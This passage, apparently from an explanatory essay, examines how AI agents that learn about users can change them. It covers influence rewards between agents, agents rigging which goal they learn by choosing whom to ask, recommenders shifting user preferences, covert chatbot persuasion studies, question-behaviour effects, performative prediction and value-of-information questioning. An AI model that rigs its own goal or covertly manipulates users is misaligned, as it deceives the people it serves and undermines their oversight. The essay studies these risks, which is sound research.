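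The results were surprisingly benign. Jaques and colleagues used two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In both games, groups with the influence bonus collected more than groups without it, and in one, Harvest, agents without the bonus hardly learned at all. In the other game, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The others could therefore learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see, which gave it influence over where they went.

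In another experiment, agents could send each other symbols and earned the bonus when a symbol changed what another agent did. The agents that were influenced most tended to earn more from the game itself, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games. Jaques and colleagues explain that listeners could ignore any message and were trained only on their own game rewards, so they learned to respond only to messages that helped them.

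People have much less protection than the listeners did. The listeners learned over a very long period of training which messages were worth following, so a liar would have lost its influence. But a person may talk to a chatbot only a few times and never find out that its advice was bad. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that honesty might not hold up in one-off encounters, and that agents can influence each other's actions in uncooperative ways.

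In the last experiment by Jaques and colleagues, each agent estimated its influence on the others using its own model of them. A system with a good user model could estimate its influence on people the same way. The agents received the bonus only for influencing agents they could see, because their predictions were more accurate at close range. Jaques and colleagues point out that this might encourage agents to stay near each other. A robot with the same rule would have an incentive to follow people around.

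### Choosing whom to ask

An agent can also steer what it learns without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 points and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the higher-scoring answer by asking the mother.

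Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. They tested the difference in a small grid world where each step costs 0.1 points:

- **A pointless question.** The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother, asked, and came back for the banker's money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9, but under the agent's learning rule only an answer it had actually received could settle the question.
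- **A question avoided.** Both parents would say "doctor". The agent asked neither and took the banker's money, since an unsettled goal still counted half of the 10 points. By its own reckoning it scored 4.9. Judged by the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1.

An exploration bonus would solve only part of this problem. Asking either parent takes the agent from 50–50 about its goal to certain, so a bonus for reducing entropy would reward asking with 1 bit. When both parents say "doctor", asking the father and then doing what he says scores 0.7, so the bonus would get the agent to ask only if each bit were worth more than 4.2 points. When the parents disagree, the bonus is the same for asking either one, so the agent still picks the mother. A chatbot could similarly rig what it learns about a user by asking a leading question, or by asking when the user is most likely to give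 a convenient answer.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. They compare three instructions about a goal written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a goal that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is whatever someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent again gains nothing by tampering.

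For a chatbot, this would mean serving the preferences the user would have had without it. Nobody can observe those preferences in an individual user. A company could estimate them on average by comparing its users with similar people who don't use the chatbot, but it would need to do this before everyone had started using it.

### Which influence is illegitimate?

Even a designer who could measure every change in a user would have to decide which ones to prevent. Good teachers, doctors and friends all change what people want. Krueger and colleagues note that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. The latter could discourage changes that result from good arguments.

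*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. An AI that always uses Bob's initial scores will leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, that AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he might otherwise have lost interest.

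We can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right. If the example involved piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, but many parents would defend the influence, since a child may hate practicing at first and later love it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences change. They found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations.

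Everyday tests of legitimacy have counterexamples too. One test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user initially approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, so this test would count changing them as illegitimate. Another test is whether the person approves afterwards, which would wrongly count the change to Bob as legitimate because he approves of it.

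A third test is whether the agent's method is persuasion or manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding this by deceiving them. The chatbot that lied about bookings would fail this test. The recommender that polarized its readers would pass if it used accurate articles from respectable newspapers, as it could have. The problem there seems to be its reason for choosing the articles, which readers can't inspect.

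The comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose does detect this case, because the recommender would have chosen differently if its articles had no effect on opinions. But it would also flag a good piano teacher, since much of what the teacher does makes sense only because it changes the pupil. The comparison can therefore show when a system's behaviour depends on changing people, but someone still has to judge whether the change is acceptable. That judgement is easier in one respect with an exploration bonus, because making someone simpler or less settled so that a user model scores better does not benefit the person at all.

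### How far can a chatbot move people?

These incentives matter only if AI systems can change people, and they can in conversations about a set topic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much for charity as canvassers from a fundraising firm. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

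The effect was much smaller in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

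| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the more sensitive attitude scale did detect a small effect.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the topic, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The relevant passages were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't explain everything, since participants whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with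 the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded.

Covert persuasion also made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that measured only engagement might therefore do worse with covert persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts the strong results in studies with a lack of evidence for AI persuasion in the real world.

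This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly remake its users' politics through occasional remarks. It is weaker evidence about an exploration bonus. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot instructions but did not train it to persuade, so, unlike the chatbots of Williams and colleagues, it could not learn what worked. A chatbot that learns about its users also has more opportunities to influence them. A tutor, for example, can discuss in every lesson how a pupil likes to learn. Attitudes did move when Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The shift was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

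Averages can also hide harm concentrated in a few people. A mean change of 1 point could come from everyone moving by 1 point, or from 2% of people moving by 50 and the rest not moving. Velez and colleagues compared several groups of users and found few clear differences, but their chatbot was not searching for the people it could move most.

Unsettling people may also be easier than winning them over. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken others'. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no sign that they could increase it. An agent rewarded for new information wouldn't need to move anyone in a particular direction, and even small effects would increase its bonus. If it raised the chance of a flip between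 sessions from 10% to 11%, the bonus it could earn in each later session would rise by about 8%.

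## Do people change because they are being studied?

People can also change when the agent gains nothing by changing them. A survey may remind someone of a check-up they had been putting off, and a driver may turn aggressive because a car keeps testing them. Researchers call this reactivity. It is a side effect of learning about people, so it would remain even if the agent had no incentive to influence them deliberately. Its size varies widely with what the agent asks and how often.

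### Does asking about an action change it?

Psychologists test this by giving a randomly chosen group a questionnaire, which might ask whether they intend to get vaccinated, and comparing what they then do with what everyone else does. The difference is called the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found that asking increased the behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would take an action anyway, an increase of that size would raise the share to roughly 60%. The effect was larger among students, and for actions that were easy or socially approved.

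Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an increase of 0.06 standard deviations, or 2 to 3 percentage points in the same example. It also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. The effect was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. It was 0.09 in the other 37. The largest trial added a questionnaire to the letters that nearly 20,000 people in the UK received before bowel cancer screening, and found no benefit.

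Physical activity and flossing may be exceptions, with effects of 0.21 and 0.50. But the flossing figure comes from two trials with 157 people in total, and the review found no newer trials of either habit. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues and an earlier review of their own, concluded that the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

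A chatbot that asks users once whether they plan to exercise will therefore probably change their behavior very little. But an agent with an exploration bonus may affect people differently than a questionnaire does, because it can keep asking questions and base each one on the last answer.

### Preferences that form during the answer

The screening trials had a fact to discover, since each person either would or would not have gone without the questionnaire. Some questions have no such fact behind them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets like this one:

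- **The safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each pair, then later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 73% reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot. Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions, but 83% of the students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safer bet. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

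Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference while they answer a question, using whatever the question makes prominent. If so, a chatbot that asks users to choose between options and one that asks them to put a value on each could both become confident and still recommend different things. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers might be consistent with each other.

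Some preferences are harder to change. Someone with a nut allergy will avoid nuts however a chatbot words the question. The bets in the experiment were unfamiliar and nearly equal in value, which makes people easier to sway. But some methods for choosing training comparisons look for options that are hard to choose between, so they will ask about options like these more often than random selection would.

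### Acting differently for a machine that learns

People may also change their behaviour because they know a machine is learning from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five studies using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a small sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

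Those participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis.

The researchers did not ask participants why they acted this way. Kool told WashU that participants may not have felt any duty to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), distinguishes an intuitive response to social norms from a deliberate attempt to gain something. Someone who follows a norm may give a system that learns from people a distorted but steady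 picture, whereas someone acting strategically has a reason to change their answers whenever the system starts using those answers differently.

Participants kept their new habits after the training ended, which suggests they weren't only performing for the AI. This is the most troublesome result for user modeling, because an AI trained on their choices might have described their new habits accurately and their old ones badly.

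### Prompts that wear out

The best evidence about longer contact comes from health apps. In a micro-randomised trial, the app repeatedly randomises whether the same person receives a prompt. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a prompt and whether it changes over weeks or months.

HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks and breaks from sitting. Its first trial followed 44 adults for six weeks, with up to five suggestions a day. At the start, a suggestion added 167 steps (a 66% increase) over the next half-hour. Averaged over the whole trial, it added 35 steps (14%), which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a similar decline among 93 students. A text message initially added 729 steps a day, but the effect shrank over the six weeks.

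This fading is called habituation, although the effect can also shrink for other reasons, such as a new app losing its appeal. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) notes that people's sensitivity to prompts may partly recover after a break. A change in what people want would not obviously reverse this way.

Repeated requests for information can also lose their effect. *Engagement in mHealth-Prompted Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring* compared daily and weekly prompts asking people to take their own blood pressure. Those who received weekly prompts engaged more. The researchers suggest that the daily group had got used to the notifications and begun to ignore them, or were frustrated.

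An app can't easily tell these explanations apart, because it records only that nobody replied. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response may be a sign of disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. An agent that ignores missing replies would learn mostly from the people who are still willing to reply.

### How the apps count the burden

HeartSteps and the toothbrushing app Oralytics both use learning algorithms to decide when to send a prompt. An algorithm that optimized only for the immediate benefit would send too many prompts, because the drawbacks appear later.

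Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, give each user a "dosage", a running count of recent suggestions that stands in for burden:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

With five decisions a day, a suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. The algorithm estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future activity at the current dosage, and sends one with a probability based on how likely the immediate benefit is to exceed that reduction. Liao and colleagues keep this probability away from 0 and 1 so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards, which means that even a user who never responds will occasionally receive a suggestion. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a HeartSteps trial that randomises suggestions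 for a year.

Oralytics subtracts the burden from the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define it as

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. There is no penalty for a prompt if the user has received few lately. One penalty applies if the app has sent prompts at more than about 80% of recent opportunities. Another applies above about 50%, but only to people who already brush well, because the researchers expected them to lose patience sooner. Recent prompts count more than those from a week ago.

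*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 dental patients each used the app for 70 days. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt helped if the person had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help if the person was brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. To check whether these patterns were due to chance, the researchers reran the algorithm 500 times in simulations where prompts had no benefit in the situation under test. Both patterns held up, but a third apparent pattern looked no different from chance.

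These costs only estimate burden. Both apps count the prompts they have sent, so two users can have the same dosage even if one enjoys the prompts and the other resents them. Experts chose Oralytics' thresholds before the trial, and the algorithm could not revise them.

### What does the agent's belief describe?

Most of the methods in earlier sections treat a person's type as fixed while the agent measures it. Suppose a chatbot asks pupils whether they prefer stories or hands-on activities, expects an even split, and assumes that nine in ten answers are accurate. By the formula for information gain, each answer is worth 0.53 bits. The table shows what it is really worth under three assumptions about the effect of asking:

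| Effect of the question | Gain the chatbot calculates | Information about the pupil before the question | Information about the pupil afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One pupil in five switches preference after answering | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Pupils had no preference, and nine in ten adopt the one they named | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

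The chatbot earns the same bonus in every case, even though its confident belief in the second case describes the person as they were before the question changed them, and in the third describes them as they are only because of the question.

A grounded reward would catch the second case if the designer checked the pupils' preferences again later. It would miss the third, because those pupils now really prefer what they named. To detect the third case, researchers could vary the wording at random, or leave some pupils unasked, and compare the groups, as the question-behaviour trials do. The comparison would show only the average effect of asking, not the effect on a particular pupil.

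In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) build the effect of measuring into the model. At each step, the agent decides whether to survey the user and then whether to send a prompt. The user's next state depends on both decisions and the current state. The survey earns no reward of its own, and any harm it does appears only through the user's later states.

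Gao and colleagues prove that measuring can still be worthwhile, because an agent that knows the user's state can choose better prompts. They also point out that the agent may never be able to stop measuring, because a person's state keeps changing in ways that even a perfect model can't fully predict. They tested their algorithm on simulated HeartSteps users, whose hidden state was their commitment to being active.

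Their model covers the second row of the table but not the third. It assumes that a survey reveals the user's true state at that moment and changes it only afterwards. If the user forms the answer in response to the question, there is no earlier state for the survey to reveal.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

A system can affect people without asking them anything, by acting on its predictions about them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

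The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues ask where repeated retraining ends up. A model is at a stable point if it is the best possible fit to the behaviour that it causes, so that retraining would leave it unchanged:

stable model = the model with the lowest error on data collected while that same model is in use

One of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can be adapted to a tutoring app. Suppose 70% of pupils would choose a hands-on exercise if the app made a neutral prediction of 50%. The app promotes these exercises more when its prediction is higher, so each extra 10 points in the prediction adds 2.5 points to the share of pupils who choose them. If the app starts by predicting 70%, 75% of pupils choose the exercise. After retraining, it predicts 75% and 76.25% choose it. With further retraining, the prediction and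 the share soon settle at about 76.7%.

| Model | Prediction | Pupils who choose the exercise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the app was in use | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest error of all | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is accurate about its current pupils, but it overstates how many would have chosen the exercise under a neutral prediction. The last model has a lower error, even though it overestimates by 10 points, because it makes the pupils' choices more uniform. Ordinary retraining doesn't select for this effect, but choosing models by their error in actual use could, much as population-based training selected for similar effects in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

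Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest error. When people respond strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more and always 1 if it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, as it might with a user who always does the opposite of what an app predicts.

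Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the need for assumptions about how people respond. They show that any algorithm that does about as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight converges to a stable mixture, in which the system picks at random among several models. With the contrary user, the system could switch between predicting exactly 50% and slightly less. Each outcome would then occur half the time, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on that record.

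Accuracy in hindsight is a weak guarantee when the system helped produce the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, which raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. Suppose a pupil comes to like whichever teaching style the tutor uses. The predictions "prefers stories" and "prefers hands-on activities" are then both stable, because each will prove perfectly accurate if the tutor acts on it. Their accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, even if the pupil would learn far more from one of them.

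People can also change what a model sees without changing the thing it is trying to predict. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, although their chance of repaying stays the same. In the simulation, each applicant changes a detail by

change = −ε × the weight the model gives that detail

where a larger ε means that changing details is easier. Applicants therefore distort most the details that the model relies on most. By the same logic, if users learned that a chatbot judged their mood from late-night messages, those who wanted privacy would start by changing when they wrote. The health trials show people going quiet but don't show how often people mislead a system in this way.

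The original theory also leaves out habituation, because it assumes that the same model produces the same behaviour whenever it is used. In the HeartSteps trial, however, suggestions lost much of their effect within six weeks. A model fitted to users' behaviour in the first week would be out of date by the sixth, even if nobody had changed the model.

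## How much should the agent ask, and about what?

People tire of questions, and some questions change them, so an agent has to choose its questions carefully. An information-gain bonus is a poor guide because it rewards every bit of information equally, whatever the bit concerns. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate about relocating or about preferring coffee to tea. Either answer can provide 1 bit, but only the first is likely to matter for the job. An agent that asks about drinks is seeking irrelevant novelty, as some game-playing agents did, but it needs a person to supply that novelty.

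### What is an answer worth?

Suppose a fitness chatbot has to recommend one of two exercise plans, and half of its users have an injury:

| | Healthy user | Injured user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (hard) | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Plan B (gentle) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the chatbot asks nothing, its best choice is Plan B, worth 4. If it asks about injuries and gets a truthful answer, it can give Plan A to healthy users and Plan B to injured ones, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The question is therefore worth 7 − 4 = 3.

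The chatbot could also ask whether the user is religious. If half of its users are, the answer again carries 1 bit. But neither plan suits religious people better or worse, so the chatbot recommends Plan B either way, the average stays at 4, and the question is worth 0. An answer's value depends on the decision it could affect, so the question might be worth something if Plan A required hard training during a religious fast.

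Decision theorists worked out this measure, the value of information, in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to chatbots:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

The agent subtracts the burden of asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest net value, and stops asking when no question has a net value above zero.

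The number of bits doesn't even rank questions on the same subject correctly. Here is the injury question for groups of users with different injury rates:

| Chance of injury | Information in the answer | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | Plan A, worth 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | Either plan, worth 4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1 bit | Plan B, worth 4 | 3 |
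| 80% | 0.72 bits | Plan B, worth 4 | 1.2 |

The answer is most informative at a probability of 50%, but most valuable at 20%, where the two plans are tied. At 80%, it is as informative as at 20% but a quarter as valuable.

An informative answer about the right subject can also be useless. Suppose again that half of users are injured, but that only 80% of answers are accurate. A user who reports no injury still has a 20% chance of having one, so Plan A is worth 4, the same as Plan B. The answer carries 0.28 bits of information, but it doesn't help the chatbot choose a better plan.

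According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has positive value as information only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation matters for questions such as "Shall I cancel your old booking?", where an agent may be sure that the user will say yes and still need to ask.

### Why an ideal planner needs no bonus

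Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe an ideal planner that treats its own knowledge as part of its situation. Asking a question, like walking through a door, then takes some effort and leads to a new situation, one in which the planner knows more. The planner decides whether to ask by comparing the reward it can expect from that new situation with the reward it can expect if it doesn't ask.

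Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or give up 5 to crawl to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being the better source of food. If later rewards count for enough, the ideal caterpillar checks the bush, because it can stay there if it finds food and otherwise go back to the weed for good. If later rewards count for little, it stays on the weed. In both cases it explores the right amount using the task reward alone.

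The same is true of the fitness chatbot, since the 3 points from asking about injuries are already part of the task reward. Suppose each question costs the user 0.5 points' worth of patience, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 point per bit:

| | Injury question | Religion question |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 3 | 0 |
| After the cost of asking | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| After adding the bonus | 3.5 | 0.5 |

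The planner would ask only about injuries, but the bonus makes it ask about religion too. A planner that already asks every question worth asking gains nothing from a bonus, which can only add questions that aren't worth asking.

### Why engineers use one anyway

Real training can't do this calculation well. The fitness example needed only four payoffs and one probability, but a real chatbot would need the probability of every relevant fact about the user, the likely answers to every question, the value of every recommendation to every kind of person, and how each answer changes what to ask next. Lidayan and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses are popular because common learning algorithms don't inherently account for the value of information.

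Trial-and-error learning adds another difficulty, because the injury question is worth 3 points only if the chatbot acts on the answer. Early in training, the chatbot may ask about injuries and then recommend Plan B to everyone. It then scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, less than the 4 it would have scored without asking. Training therefore discourages the question before the chatbot has learned to use the answer. A bonus can keep it asking in the meantime, which may partly explain why bonuses helped Wan and colleagues' chatbots recommend the right exercise strategy.

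Simplified calculations can miss good questions too. Suppose the chatbot can ask two questions that bear on injury, and each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Either question alone is worth 0, as before. But if the chatbot asks both, and recommends Plan A only when both answers point to a healthy user, its average rises from 4 to 5.44. A chatbot that looks only one question ahead would ask neither, but an information bonus could get it to ask the first.

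A bonus can therefore be a useful substitute for planning, provided it doesn't distort what the agent ends up doing. Lidayan and colleagues extend the theory of potential-based shaping to bonuses that come from a score of everything the agent has experienced. They prove that once training has settled, such a bonus can't leave the agent with a policy that earns more in total but less of the task reward, as long as the score never falls and has an upper limit. The proof covers only the final policy, so the agent could still ask a great many people about their religion during training.

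### Can a language model do the sums?

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the value of each question without any further training. The model assigns probabilities to the possible facts, such as which of 15 diseases a patient has. For each candidate question, it lists the possible answers and estimates how likely each one is and how it would change those probabilities. A short program then applies the formula.

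They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. The rival methods asked a fixed number of questions, or kept asking until the model was confident enough. The researchers tuned those rivals separately for each task and cost, and the new method still matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table shows Gemini's scores on a mixture of animals and diseases:

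| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

The advantage came partly from taking the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so with the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped.

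The bottom row shows the method's weakness, because an agent that valued its questions correctly should not, on average, do worse than one that asks nothing. This agent probably overestimated the value of its questions, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The agent also looks only one question ahead. The researchers chose the costs of asking, and those costs did not account for people getting tired of repeated questions.

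### When there is no decision to improve

Some conversations don't lead to a particular decision. De Lima and Yang point out that an interviewer recording someone's life story wants valuable facts without knowing in advance what they will be or who will use them. If a job candidate mentions having worked at NASA, the interviewer can ask a new set of questions that no checklist would have included. The formula can't be applied in such cases, so the designer may let a language model choose what to ask.

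De Lima and Yang showed short arguments on controversial topics to 11 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model whether the information was worth pursuing for a stated aim and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". The probabilities often differed between models. One argument was that having many parties makes it harder to win a majority. When the aim was an interview about opposing collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.97 or higher, while three Qwen models gave it a probability of about zero.

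These differences added up over a simulated interview of 100 steps. At each step, the model chose one of seven views to ask about, and a virtual coin toss decided whether the respondent held it. Phi-4-mini covered an average of 23 topics and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, compared with 33 for choosing at random, although nobody had told either model to favor depth or breadth.

Most of the models also had to be told not to repeat themselves. When the instructions said that repeated information was less valuable, 4% of the views Qwen2.5-14B chose were similar to one the respondent had already confirmed, compared with 21% when it couldn't see the earlier answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve. Without that instruction, even the larger model rated the repeated views almost as highly as before. Several of these models are two years old, and the respondent had no real opinions, so the figures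 are weak evidence of how a leading chatbot would interview a person. They do suggest that models can interpret an instruction like "ask whatever seems worth knowing" very differently.

Another option is to reward completeness. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a full written profile of a film-watcher and delete it piece by piece, from specific details such as favourite directors to general ones such as genres. For each deleted piece, a language model writes a question that would reveal it. They then train a second model on these steps in reverse, so it learns to start with an empty profile and ask questions until the profile is full.

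The method produces a sensible order of questions, and the profiles contain only things that help to predict film ratings. But the aim is to fill in the profile, even if the next detail wouldn't change the recommendation. If a company used the same method with profiles that included religion or income, the model would learn to ask about those too.

### Charging for tiresome questions

A designer can also teach an agent what questions cost by subtracting points for them in training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with agents that fix software or research a topic. They took detailed requests, made them vague, and gave the details only to a simulated user. The agent could then ask for what was missing:

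- If the full request contained the answer, the question counted as low-effort. A session in which every question was low-effort earned a bonus of 0.05.
- If the user thought about the question and couldn't answer it, the agent lost 0.1.
- If the user would have had to do extra work, such as reading through code, the agent lost 0.5.

The simulated users also had preferences about the conversation itself. Some wanted no questions, for example, and others wanted them only at the beginning. The agent gained or lost points according to whether it complied. The table shows the results for finding the parts of a program that needed changing, where accuracy is out of 100:

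| Training reward | Accuracy | Sessions with low user effort | Sessions that respected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39 | 44% | 69% |
| Task only | 57 | 42% | 57% |
| Task and preferences | 53 | 38% | 94% |
| Task, preferences and effort | 56 | 76% | 89% |

The last column covers only sessions in which the agent asked something. Training on the task alone improved the agent's performance but made it worse at respecting users' wishes. Adding a penalty for effort did not reduce accuracy, and Sun and colleagues think it may even have helped, because agents that weren't penalized for poor questions asked many that didn't address the real obstacle. The fully trained agent went from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per session, but most of the additional questions were easy to answer. It also learned to ask about every vague request and seldom about precise ones.

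Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 software problems. Participants thought the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. However, the trained agent asked real people more high-effort questions than either of the other agents, although it had almost stopped asking such questions in simulation. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, or said that the agent kept repeating itself when they didn't have the details it wanted. The simulated users evidently didn't reflect what real people find tiring.

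### Who loses when the agent doesn't ask?

Asking fewer questions isn't always kinder. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse a chatbot that has to get a number of yes-or-no preferences right, such as the details of a holiday. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and individuals may depart from their group's pattern. The chatbot asks about some of the preferences and guesses the rest. The user's score is

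number of preferences − questions asked − wrong guesses

Suppose there are six preferences, everyone follows their group's pattern exactly, and 90% of users belong to the majority:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing, and assume the majority's tastes | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Ask one question | 5 | 5 | 5 |

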